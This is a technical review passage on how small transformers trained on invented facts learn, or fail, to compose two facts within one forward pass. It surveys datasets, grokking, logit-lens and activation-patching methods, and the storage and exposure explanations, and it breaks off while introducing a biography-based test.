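# How transformers trained on synthetic facts learn to combine them

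## How the experiments are built and measured

A language model stores facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, it might store that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. The question "What year was Barack's wife born?" requires both facts but doesn't name Michelle. This is a *two-hop question*, and Michelle, who connects the two facts, is its *bridge entity*. A model can write out "Barack's wife is Michelle" before answering, or it can output "1964" immediately, in which case any combining has to happen inside the network. Researchers call the second route implicit reasoning or *latent composition*.

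Since 2024, several groups have studied latent composition by training small transformers on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them. The models memorize the training set quickly, and much later they begin to correctly answer two-hop questions that were left out of training. But standard transformers still fail on questions whose second fact was never used in a training conclusion, even though they can correctly reproduce that fact on its own. The groups largely agree on this pattern but disagree about its cause.

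### Why the facts are invented

When a commercial chatbot gives 1964 as the birth year of Barack Obama's wife, it may have combined two facts, or its training text may have contained the whole statement many times. Outsiders can rarely check, because most developers do not publish their training data. A model can also answer correctly through a shortcut, without memorizing the full statement or combining the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that merely associates Johansson's name with the United States gets the answer right without using her birth year, 1984. By their count, 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts. Their own test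 drops every question whose subject and answer occur together in any of about 4.8 billion public documents. This filter lowers the risk considerably, but the documents are only a substitute for the training data, which the researchers could not inspect.

Invented facts remove this difficulty because the experimenters generate every training example and so know exactly which conclusions appeared in training. The drawback is that the setup is less realistic. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, whose design most later studies copy, but argue that a solid result in an artificial setting is worth more than a doubtful one in a realistic setting.

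### One forward pass

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of *tokens*. In most of these experiments every entity and every relation is a single token, so the question about Barack's wife is three tokens: Barack, wife, birth year. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, a step called attention copies information between positions, and a second step transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*. An output layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the answer. One run through the whole network is a *forward pass*.

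Information in these networks flows only from left to right, so the hidden states at "wife" cannot depend on what comes after it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that the network therefore computes exactly the same states at "wife" whether the input stops there, as a request for a single fact, or continues to "birth year". Training on single facts thus directly shapes the states that two-hop questions rely on.

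Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the seventh layer cannot look up a fact stored only in the second. A *looped transformer* applies the same layers two or more times, so every pass can use the same stored facts.

### The standard dataset

Wang and colleagues train a network of the GPT-2 design, with eight layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. The data for their main setting come from the following recipe:

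1. Create 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each an arbitrary token without meaning.
2. Give every entity 20 different relations at random, and let each relation point to a random entity. This makes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 *atomic facts*, triples such as (Barack, wife, Michelle).
3. Divide the atomic facts at random in the proportion 95:5. The 38,000 facts in the larger group are *in-distribution* (ID) and the 2,000 in the smaller group are *out-of-distribution* (OOD).
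4. Chain pairs of ID facts into *inferred facts*. From (Barack, wife, Michelle) and (Michelle, birth year, 1964) follows the inferred fact (Barack, wife, birth year, 1964).
5. Train on all 40,000 atomic facts, ID and OOD alike, and on a random selection of the inferred facts.

The names are only for the reader. The network receives something closer to "entity 417, relation 52, relation 9", and the answer can't be guessed from the symbols themselves.

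Any of the 38,000 ID facts can be the first step of a chain. It leads to a bridge entity with 20 facts of its own, of which on average 19 are ID and one is OOD. About 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 conclusions therefore follow from chains made wholly of ID facts, but only about 2,000 × 1 = 2,000 follow from chains made wholly of OOD facts.

The *inferred-to-atomic ratio*, φ, is the number of inferred facts in training divided by the number of ID atomic facts. Wang and colleagues often set it to 7.2, which gives 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 inferred facts, a little over a third of the ID chains. The average ID fact is then the first step of about seven inferred facts in training and the second step of about seven, while OOD facts are not used in any. In this world φ can be at most about 19, and Wang and colleagues go as high as 18 because models generalize sooner when the ratio is higher. This setup has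 become standard. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use the same 40,000 atomic and 273,600 inferred facts, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) repeats the split into 38,000 and 2,000.

A two-hop question draws on two facts, and each can come from either group, so there are four types of question. The two letters in each label give the groups of the first and second facts, in that order. The table shows an example of each type, using the question (Barack, wife, birth year).

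| Type | (Barack, wife, Michelle) | (Michelle, birth year, 1964) | Chains of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | ID | ID | about 722,000, of which 273,600 are in training |
| OI | OOD | ID | about 38,000, none in training |
| IO | ID | OOD | about 38,000, none in training |
| OO | OOD | OOD | about 2,000, none in training |

For a held-out II question, training omits this one combination but uses both facts in others. For example, it may include (Barack, wife, university), which starts with the step to Michelle, and (Malia, mother, birth year), which ends with the step from Michelle to 1964. For an OI question, the marriage appears in training only as a bare statement, but the question about Malia still uses the step from Michelle to her birth year. For an IO question, training uses the marriage to reach Michelle's university and her other attributes, but no training question ends in her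 birth year. For an OO question, both facts appear in training only as bare statements.

Wang and colleagues test only II and OO questions, so they can tell that something fails but not at which step. Ye and colleagues add OI and IO questions to separate the two steps. They report 3,000 test questions of each type, although the recipe should produce only about 2,000 distinct OO chains. Kohli and colleagues have nearly 2,000 OO chains, close to the expected number. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses all four types, but its φ is the proportion used to split the atomic facts into ID and OOD, not the ratio defined above.

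A model that answered all four types correctly would show *systematic generalization*, meaning it could apply the rule to any fact it had learned, even one that training never combined with another.

### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In the recipe above, "out-of-distribution" describes individual facts, which all belong to one graph and share the same entities. If Michelle's birth year, 1964, is an OOD fact, she still has about 19 ID facts. The training set therefore has plenty of questions that use her as a bridge to those facts, but none that lead through her to 1964.

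Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, apply the term "OOD" to a whole population of entities. They build two graphs of 500 entities each, which share 50 relations but no entities. Every entity has 10 outgoing facts, so each graph holds 5,000 atomic facts and 50,000 two-hop chains. Training covers the atomic facts of both graphs but takes its 10,000 two-hop questions from the first graph alone. The OOD test consists of 2,000 questions about the second graph, where no entity has served as a bridge in a two-hop training question. In the earlier example, Barack, Michelle and everyone connected with them would be in the second graph, and the network would have learned how "wife" and "birth year" work in two-hop questions only from questions about people in the first graph.

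Fu and colleagues describe this separation as following Wang and colleagues, who in fact divide the facts of a single graph. The two tests also differ in more than entity overlap. In the two-graph design, half of all atomic facts are OOD, compared with 5% in the single-graph design, and φ is only 2. Scores on the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses "OOD" in a third sense, for questions with at least one step that never occurs in training. Nobody could answer such questions except by luck, and the paper includes them only as a control.

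### What the loss rewards, and when generalization appears

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives the correct token a low probability. Almost all the controlled studies use an *answer-only loss*, which counts only the network's prediction of the answer. For a question (h, r1, r2) with the answer t, this loss is −log p(t | h, r1, r2). Language models learn from a *next-token loss*, which averages the negative log probability of every token after the first, given the tokens before it.

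Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, show why the difference between next-token and answer-only loss could matter by writing the facts as sentences of a miniature language. An atomic fact reads "Barack 's wife is Michelle ." and an inferred fact reads "Barack 's wife 's birth-year is 1964 ." The context does not determine whether "Barack 's wife" is followed by "is" or another "'s", or which of Michelle's relations follows that second "'s". Under the next-token loss, the network must still learn to predict these tokens, in proportions that depend on which sentences the training set contains. Under the answer-only loss, those positions have no target, so the network can use them to identify Michelle. Results obtained with one loss therefore may not hold for the other.

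These experiments also run unusually long. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, or weight updates, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half, with very little sign of progress before step 100,000. They use "grokking" to mean generalization that appears only after training far beyond the point where the network fits the training set. Wang and colleagues found the same delay with facts. Their network passed 99% accuracy on the training set at around 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on held-out II questions had never exceeded 9.2%, and it needed about 50 times as many steps to approach perfect accuracy on them. Its accuracy on OO questions was still zero after 2 million steps.

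Researchers often describe the change in terms of two *circuits*, or working parts, inside one network. The *memorizing circuit* recalls each training answer separately. The *generalizing circuit* works the answer out from atomic facts and gradually takes over. The studies also examine hidden states, because accuracy curves alone cannot show how a circuit works.

### Reading a hidden state and replacing it

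The *logit lens* feeds a hidden state from the middle of the network to the output layer in place of the final hidden state. In the running example, the natural place to apply it is the position of "wife" after layer 5. If the top prediction there is "Michelle", the network has found the bridge by that layer.

Even when the lens shows that the network has found the bridge, the network may not use it. Training on atomic facts already pushes the network to produce "Michelle" at this position, whether or not any later computation depends on it. Ye and colleagues could read the correct bridge from 92.1% of the states that came from ID facts during the memorization phase, when the network could answer hardly any new two-hop questions. The lens can also miss information that a state carries in a form the output layer does not pick up. In one variant, Ye and colleagues removed the ID atomic facts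 from training. The network at first produced some of the missing facts when given a subject and a relation, then lost that ability, while its accuracy on held-out II questions kept rising.

*Activation patching* goes further and intervenes. Wang and colleagues, who call it causal tracing, do it in three steps:

1. Run the network on (Barack, wife, birth year) and record the answer, 1964.
2. Run it on an input that differs in one token and has a different answer, such as (Barack, mother, birth year), and store the hidden states.
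3. Repeat the first run, but replace the state at "wife" after layer 5 with the stored state from "mother", and let the remaining layers finish.

If the answer changes, it depended on the state. The share of answers that change over many examples measures how strong this dependence is. A change to an arbitrary year is weak evidence of what the state represents, because damaging a state can also change the answer. Ye and colleagues therefore move the state that should represent Michelle into an unrelated question, such as (Angela, husband, birthplace), and count a success only if the network outputs Michelle's birthplace. Zhang and colleagues replace the state with another version of the same entity, such as Michelle as reached through (Malia, mother). If the answer stays 1964, the two versions are interchangeable for the later layers.

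*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the limits of the method. Inserting a state from an altered run into a normal one tests whether the original state was necessary for the answer. Inserting a normal state into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and neither result implies the other. A patch detects only what differs between the two inputs, so swapping "wife" for "mother" does not reveal components that treat both alike. A patch with no effect is ambiguous, since another part of the network may compensate. The results also hold only for the kind of inputs tested, which is a problem when the question is why a network treats ID and OOD facts differently.

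### Four explanations

In the *storage view* of Wang and colleagues, each step of the computation looks up facts in its own layers, and the layers for the second step hold only the facts that training questions used there. In the *exposure view*, which comes from Ye and colleagues, a network can use a fact as a second step only if a training question has already used it as a second step. Zhang and colleagues argue for a *representation view*, in which the network does find the bridge but holds it in a form that its later layers have not learned to combine with an OOD fact. In the *pattern-matching view*, which builds on Chang and colleagues, the network learns which beginnings of questions are interchangeable because they led to the same answers in training. It learns no reusable rule and generalizes only as far as these substitutions allow.

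## The storage view: each step has its own copy of the facts

In the storage view, a standard transformer looks up the first fact of a two-hop question in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it must store a fact in both places to use it in both steps. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if two-hop training questions use it as the second step. Wang and colleagues reached this explanation by tracing how one trained network computes its answers.

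That network, with eight layers of 12 parallel attention heads, eventually mastered held-out II questions but never answered an OO question correctly. Too little training on the OOD facts can't explain this failure. The training set holds 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 examples, so at 512 examples per step, one pass takes about 613 steps. The network fitted the training set in about 23 passes and mastered the II questions after more than 1,000. By the end of the run's 2 million steps, it had been trained on every OOD fact more than 3,200 times, always as a bare statement.

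### The path from question to answer

For the analysis of its inner workings, Wang and colleagues took a network trained at φ = 9.0 and 300 two-hop questions from its training set. The network answers these correctly from early in training, so the same questions can serve for comparing early and late stages. Late in training, the computation for (Barack, wife, birth year) runs as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 5, the network combines "Barack" and "wife". After layer 5, the hidden state at "wife" represents Michelle.
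2. Over the same layers, the state at "birth year" keeps representing the relation "birth year" and nothing about Barack or his wife.
3. In layers 6 to 8, attention brings Michelle over from the position of "wife", and the network fetches 1964. The state at "birth year" after layer 8 gives the answer.

Wang and colleagues count the input vectors as layer 0, so they describe the lower part as layers 0 to 5 and the upper part as layers 5 to 8. The boundary matters because attention in one layer can read only what the layer before it produced. Michelle appears at "wife" after layer 5, so only layers 6, 7 and 8 can retrieve her birth year.

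Two other groups placed the boundary at the same depth in networks of the same size. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the positions of both relations. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the first relation. After that layer, at the second relation, the relation's own token became less probable and the final answer became more probable. Ye and colleagues moved hidden states between unrelated questions and found that the states carrying a usable bridge were mostly in the middle layers, at the first relation.

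### How patching and pruning established the circuit

Wang and colleagues applied activation patching to the hidden states at all three positions after each of layers 1 to 7. They measured the strength of each state's connection to the output as the share of the 300 questions whose answer changed when they patched that state.

They then kept only layers 0, 5 and 8, which gives nine states across the three positions. They removed the states at "Barack" and "wife" after layer 8 because no later layer can use them. They also removed the state at "Barack" after layer 5 because replacing it hardly affects the answer once the network has generalized. This leaves the three input tokens, the layer 5 states at "wife" and "birth year", and the output.

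In a further test, changing "Barack" or "wife" in the input did not change what the logit lens read from the middle state at "birth year". This is the main evidence that the second lookup happens late. If the network had already started computing 1964 at that position, the state should have depended on whose wife the question was about. However, the test records only the top token, so it could have missed a weaker trace of Barack or Michelle.

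The resulting diagram is simplified, because Wang and colleagues removed weak connections. It also shows a late stage of training. When the network first fits the training set, the connection from the bridge to the answer is very weak.

The behaviour that the circuit is meant to explain holds across model sizes and numbers of entities. Wang and colleagues trained larger networks at φ = 5.4, 9.0 and 18.0, and these needed fewer training steps but showed the same pattern of success and failure. OOD accuracy also stayed at zero when they changed the number of entities and kept φ at 9.0.

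Real names usually take more than one token, so they also gave every entity a first and a last name. With 50 first names and 50 last names for 2,000 entities, each name belongs to 40 of them. The network took longer to generalize to held-out II questions when more entities shared a name, but it always did eventually. OOD accuracy again stayed at zero. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information out of a hidden state, recovered the bridge's last name perfectly from the middle state at the first relation. That state therefore identifies the whole entity and doesn't just predict the next token.

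### Why the upper layers need a second copy

Suppose Michelle's birth year is an OOD fact. Training includes the bare statement (Michelle, birth year, 1964), in which Michelle is an input token. The lower layers can look up her birth year the same way they look up Barack's wife, and the upper layers only have to pass on the result.

To answer the question (Barack, wife, birth year), the network must first identify Michelle, who is not an input token. It does this only after layer 5. By then the layers that store her birth year have already run, and the computation can't return to them. The network can answer only if layers 6 to 8 also store her birth year.

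Storing an extra copy of an ID fact in the upper layers lowers the training loss. At φ = 7.2, the average ID fact is the second step of about seven training questions, and one upper copy helps with all of them. For an OOD fact, the lower copy is enough to predict the bare statement, and an upper copy would not lower the loss on any training question.

Even with the second copies, a network that works this way stores much less than one that memorizes every training example separately. It needs 40,000 facts in its lower layers and at most 38,000 in its upper layers, for a total of at most 78,000, while the memorizing network needs 313,600. Wang and colleagues also use this difference to explain why the generalizing circuit eventually replaces the memorizing one.

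The argument assumes that the first step still works on OOD facts. Wang and colleagues checked this with the logit lens and report that the middle states represent the bridge and the second relation, just as they do for ID facts. Ye and colleagues could read the correct bridge from the states for OOD facts 67.7% of the time during memorization, 81.3% once the network had generalized to II questions, and 99.8% once it had also learned OI questions.

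In Kohli and colleagues' standard eight-layer network, by contrast, the bridge became readable at around layer 5 for ID questions but only at layer 7 or later for OOD questions. They conclude that the network retrieves the first fact too late to use it. This would also be a storage problem, but it would affect the first step and make OI questions fail along with the rest. Since two groups saw OI questions succeed after long training, late retrieval probably occurs only in some networks or at some stages of training and is not the general cause. Differences in training settings may also contribute to the different results. Wang and colleagues, for example, used ten times as much weight decay, which pushes weights to be small.

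The other half of the argument, that OOD facts are missing from the upper layers, has less direct support. Wang and colleagues did their patching on ID questions, where the upper layers succeed. They infer that the OOD facts are missing because the network fails on OOD questions and training gives it no incentive to store those facts there. The network would fail in the same way if its upper layers contained the fact but could not retrieve it with the bridge they receive.

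### Counting the copies

If the network stores facts twice, it should need about twice as much room for them. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this with profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relations to other people, such as "mother" and "boss", and four properties, such as a birth city. The networks had 250,000 to 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and their training text contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question.

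Johnston and colleagues compare three ways in which a network could answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?":

- A lookup table *h* stores the answer to every question separately: *h*(Bob, mother, boss).
- Two functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ each store the facts for one step: *f*₂(*f*₁(Bob, mother), boss).
- One reused function *f* stores the facts once and serves both steps: *f*(*f*(Bob, mother), boss).

The storage view is the second of these. The reused function needs the least storage, but the network has to run the same lookup again on its own result, which a standard transformer can't do within one forward pass.

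Identifying one person out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. With 17 relations, and leaving aside names and properties, one copy of the facts takes about 1,000 × 17 × 10 = 170,000 bits, and two copies take 340,000. A table with an answer for every person and every pair of relations takes 1,000 × 17 × 17 × 10, or about 2.9 million bits.

The three methods also differ in which new questions they can answer. Training always includes all one-hop facts, so the table below covers only what Johnston and colleagues left out of the two-hop training questions.

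| Method | Storage for 1,000 people | First fact never used as a first step | Second fact never used as a second step | Only the complete question left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2.9 million bits | fails | fails | fails |
| Two functions | 340,000 bits | fails | fails | succeeds |
| One reused function | 170,000 bits | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

To turn these requirements into a measurement, Johnston and colleagues needed to know how much a network can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that language models store at most 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The amount a trained network has stored is the total information in the dataset minus the information the network still lacks. The loss measures this missing information, which is −log₂ *p* bits for each answer, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct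 answer.

For two-hop questions, the estimate of how much information a network stores depends on the method it is assumed to use. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.81. If it used two equally reliable lookups, each was right with a probability of about 0.9, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Johnston and colleagues calculated the information content implied by each method and checked which method put the networks closest to 2 bits per parameter.

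In networks with four layers, the two-function method fitted far better than the alternatives. Under this method, the information content rose to almost 2 bits per parameter and levelled off as the networks came close to learning the whole dataset. When the networks wrote out the intermediate person's name before answering, the measurements approached the value for a single copy. This makes sense because the written name lets a network start the second lookup from the bottom layer.

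The method could also detect memorization. In a dataset with only four relations per person, small networks stored two-hop answers one by one, ran out of capacity and never learned to combine facts. What they stored matched the lookup table, and they failed on every kind of held-out question.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter is less certain than the close fit suggests, because the same setup yielded only about 1.6 on plain one-hop questions. Measured against 1.6, the two-function estimate is about a quarter too high, and a single-copy estimate, roughly half the size, would be more than a third too low. The lookup-table estimate is off by a much larger factor, so the measurements rule out the table quite firmly but favour two copies over one only modestly. Results for 12-layer networks were also less consistent, possibly because Johnston and colleagues had tuned the training settings for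 four-layer ones.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given set of random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the required hidden-state size grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If capacity grows that fast, doubling the facts does not require doubling the parameters, and the number of facts per parameter is no longer a meaningful measure.

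But this result may not apply to the profiles. Basareh and colleagues leave out the embedding table, which holds a separate vector for every entity and so grows with their datasets. Johnston and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 3,000 tokens throughout, so adding people did not add parameters.

The tests on held-out questions are the stronger part of the study because they don't rely on any estimate of capacity. Johnston and colleagues left out entities, relations, facts in the first or second step, or complete questions. The networks generalized only when the complete question was missing and both of its facts had appeared in the right positions elsewhere, as the two-function method predicts.

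The networks failed when a fact had never served as a first step. This conflicts with Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who found that networks eventually answer OI questions correctly. A likely reason is the wording. In the symbolic data, the network must produce Michelle right at "wife" to complete the bare statement, and the two-hop question starts with the same two tokens. In the profiles, the one-hop question "What was Bob's mother?" ends with a question mark, and the network can look up the answer there instead of at "mother". The two-hop question continues with "'s boss", so it has no question mark at that point. Training on a bare fact therefore teaches the first step in the symbolic data, but not necessarily in the profiles.

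Johnston and colleagues also failed to find the intermediate person represented inside their networks. Even in networks that generalized, linear probes recovered this person only slightly better than they recovered the first person's other relatives. Either the networks represent the intermediate person in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or these small networks compute the answer differently from the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe.

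### What could prove the view wrong

For the symbolic data, the storage view predicts that success depends on the second fact. A network should answer OI questions correctly, because the first fact is in the lower layers and the second has a copy in the upper ones. It should fail on IO questions, because the second fact has no copy in the upper layers. Ye et al. and Zhang et al. both observed this pattern, but it only weakly supports the storage view, since the exposure view and the representation view predict the same pattern. A standard network that reliably answered IO questions without the second fact in its upper layers would refute the storage view.

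More specifically, the storage view predicts that adding the missing fact to the upper layers should repair the failure. Zhang and colleagues took a trained network and continued training only its upper layers, from layer 5 on. They fed these layers OOD facts as pairs of hidden states, one for the subject and one for the relation, and used no two-hop questions. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially, as the storage view predicts. But the extra training also taught the upper layers to accept a subject as a hidden state, which Zhang and colleagues consider the decisive change.

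An experiment on a pretrained model suggests that storing facts in the right layers is not enough for a model to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented marriages and birthplaces to Llama 3 8B, a language model with 32 layers. They point out that if facts landed in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck. If order were the only problem, accuracy should then be around 50%, but it was at chance level. They next trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then all layers on two-hop questions, and ran this sequence twice. The model still did hardly better than chance on new two-hop questions.

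This counts against the simplest form of the storage view, in which a fact only has to be in a late enough layer. It is weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' version, in which the upper layers retrieve a fact from the hidden state that represents the bridge. Llama's later layers learned the birthplaces from questions that named the person, and may not have been able to look them up any other way. The fine-tuning was also brief compared with the more than 1,000 passes that Wang and colleagues needed.

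Work on editing facts in pretrained models gives the view some support. According to *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), a model retrieves a fact through shallow layers when a question asks for it directly, but through deeper layers when the same fact is the second step of a multi-hop question. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed single facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by altering one layer at a time.

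When the changed fact was the first step, the model answered 28.3% of two-hop questions correctly after an edit to layer 5 and 3.3% after an edit to layer 20. When it was the second step, the later edit worked better, with 10.0% correct compared with 3.9% for layer 5. The second comparison is more informative because two-hop accuracy more than doubled even though late edits generally work worse. Direct recall of the changed fact fell from 79.7% after the layer 5 edit to 28.1% after the layer 20 edit.

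Writing the second fact into six layers raised two-hop accuracy to 39.8%, which suggests that extra copies help. However, He and colleagues also found that edited models tend to output the new fact whatever the question. When the edit concerns the second step, that fact is also the correct answer to the two-hop question, so some of the gain may not come from combining facts.

Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should also help, because it makes a second copy of the facts unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found that a network with shared weights does learn to answer OOD questions, though slowly. But in Fu and colleagues' two-graph test, a looped transformer scored only 8.3% on OOD questions, even though it had found the bridge and could use all its stored facts in both passes. So a missing copy can't be the only obstacle in that setting.

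Any standard transformer that succeeds on OOD facts would also challenge the view. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an eight-layer model on a smaller world of 200 entities and 20 relations. They repeated every atomic fact in a second format, in which a placeholder token moves the relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The model eventually answered the OO questions, even though none of its two-hop training questions used an OOD fact.

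This disproves the claim that a transformer without shared layers can never combine such facts. Whether it also disproves the storage view depends on where the network stored the facts, and accuracy alone isn't enough to determine that. If patching showed that layers 6 to 8 retrieve the OOD facts, the new format would have led the network to store a second copy, which is consistent with the storage view. If those layers held no such copy, the storage view would be wrong.

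## The exposure view: a fact must have served as a second step

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to what the training questions contain and assume nothing about where the network stores its facts. They argue that a network can use Michelle's birth year as the second step of a new question only if some training question has already used it as a second step. Statements of the fact alone are not enough, however often training repeats them, and neither are questions that use it as a first step.

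### Three phases of training

Ye and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on the standard dataset for up to three weeks, because some changes come very late. Its accuracy on new questions went through three phases:

1. **Memorization.** The network fits the training set but can answer hardly any new two-hop questions.
2. **In-distribution generalization.** It learns to answer held-out II questions.
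3. **Cross-distribution generalization.** It also learns to answer OI questions.

The network never went on to succeed on IO or OO questions. Zhang and colleagues saw the same order in their network, although its accuracy on OI questions improved only partially.

The third phase depends on the mix of ID and OOD facts. Ye and colleagues varied this mix while keeping the number of two-hop questions per ID fact constant. Networks trained with 80%, 50% and 30% ID facts all learned to answer II questions, but only the 80% network went on to learn OI questions. A network trained without any ID atomic facts also failed on OI questions, even though it had the OOD facts and all the two-hop training questions.

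Three-step questions follow the same pattern. For these, Ye and colleagues used a smaller world of 1,000 entities and 100 relations, with 8,000 ID facts, 2,000 OOD facts and 120,000 three-step training questions. Each of the three facts can be ID or OOD, which gives eight types of question. The network learned to answer questions with three ID facts and questions in which only the first fact is OOD. It failed on the other six types, including questions with a single OOD fact in the middle. An OOD fact therefore blocks the answer at any step after the first, not only at the last.

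### What the training questions must contain

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues removed all atomic facts and trained only on two-hop questions. The network still learned to answer held-out II questions, but it took longer. The training data no longer included the fact that Michelle is Barack's wife, so the network could only infer from the answers that (Barack, wife) and (Malia, mother) lead to the same person.

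In another version, Ye and colleagues removed only some of the ID facts, such as (Barack, wife, Michelle), but kept the two-hop questions built on them and other facts that lead to Michelle. The network still learned to name Michelle as Barack's wife, at about the same time as it began to answer new II questions. They conclude that bare statements speed up learning by keeping the hidden states at the first relation in a form that the output layer can decode.

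Their most important experiment concerns the second step. The standard split can't show which difference between ID and OOD facts matters, because OOD facts are rarer, appear less often in training and never serve as either step of a training question. Ye and colleagues therefore took a set of ID facts and removed only the training questions that used them as second steps. If Michelle's birth year is one of these facts, the training set changes as follows:

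| Training example | Role of Michelle's birth year | Still in training? |
|---|---|---|
| (Michelle, birth year) → 1964 | bare statement | yes |
| (Michelle, birth year, *r*) → whatever *r* leads to from 1964 | first step | yes |
| (Malia, mother, birth year) → 1964 | second step | no |

The first-step questions are possible because 1964 is an entity like any other in the symbolic data and has relations of its own. After training, the network failed on II questions that needed one of the chosen facts as a second step, and its accuracy on all other question types stayed the same. Ye and colleagues first found this with a reduced training set, then repeated it with the full one to check that the reduction hadn't caused the failure.

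This is much better evidence than the failure on OOD facts alone, because the chosen facts still appear in both of the other roles. Removing the questions also makes these facts rarer in training, but rarity can't easily explain why only their use as a second step suffers. Johnston and colleagues had found the same requirement in their profiles of invented people.

The number of such uses matters too. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy at a point early in the second phase and found that it was higher on test questions whose second fact had been used more often as a second step in training. The standard dataset contains enough variation for this comparison because, if the selection is random, roughly 1,000 of the 38,000 ID facts should be the second step of at most two training questions.

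The effect suggests that the network learns the second step fact by fact. If it learned one general procedure for looking up a second fact, it should become able to answer questions with common and rare second facts at about the same time.

The network can learn to use a fact as the second step, such as Michelle's birth year, without ever seeing it stated on its own, as long as enough two-hop questions in training end with that fact. If none do, repeating the statement thousands of times doesn't help.

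### Moving the bridge from one question to another

Ye and colleagues used their transplants between unrelated questions to find out when the network has a bridge that it can actually use. A worked case, with their symbols in brackets, looks like this:

1. Run the network on (Barack, wife, birth year), or (e1, r1, r2), and store the hidden state at "wife" after layer 5. If the network has found the bridge, this state represents Michelle, or r1(e1).
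2. Run it on (Angela, husband, birthplace), or (e5, r6, r7), but replace the state at "husband" after layer 5 with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the output is Michelle's birthplace, or r7(r1(e1)).

Michelle's birthplace answers neither original question. If the network had only memorized the answers to both, the transplant might produce 1964 or the birthplace of Angela's husband, or something meaningless. To produce Michelle's birthplace, later layers must treat the transplanted state as representing a person and look up a new fact about her.

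During memorization, the success rate of transplants was close to zero at every layer and position. Once the network could answer II questions, transplanting states from ID facts worked. In the third phase, transplanting states from OOD facts also worked.

But the logit lens could already decode the bridge from 92.1% of the ID states during memorization, so training on facts stated individually makes Michelle decodable at "wife" without training later layers to use that information.

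Ye and colleagues therefore looked for another property of the states that changes when the network starts to generalize. They collected the states for Michelle from different questions, such as those starting with (Barack, wife) and (Malia, mother), and compared their directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

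It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. From this measure they built two scores, each averaged over all bridge entities:

- *ID cohesion* is the average similarity between the states for an entity that come from ID facts and the mean of those states.
- *OOD alignment* is the average similarity between the states for the same entity that come from OOD facts and that same ID mean.

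In the first phase, the states for one entity were scattered. ID cohesion then rose along with accuracy on II questions, and OOD alignment rose later, along with accuracy on OI questions. Across the different splits, OOD alignment stayed low in the two networks that never learned OI questions.

This fits the idea that later layers can reuse what they have learned about Michelle once every route to her produces a similar state. But these are correlations, and Ye and colleagues consider clustering necessary but not sufficient. When they trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same data, its ID cohesion settled early while its accuracy on II questions was still rising, so it had to learn separately how to use the clustered states.

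IO questions show most clearly that clustering isn't enough. An IO question starts with an ID fact, so its bridge state is the same as in an II question that starts with that fact. Even when all states for Michelle are tightly clustered, the network can find her university but not her birth year if only the university fact has served as a second step. Clustering can explain why the network learns to answer OI questions later than II questions, but not why it fails on IO questions.

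### A test with 100,000 biographies

The symbolic datasets have no grammar and no varied wording, so the requirement might come from their simplicity. Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested a related claim with English biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one friend, one enemy and six attributes: a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A two-hop question might ask for the birth city of Marcus Halloway's friend without naming the friend, Delia Crane.

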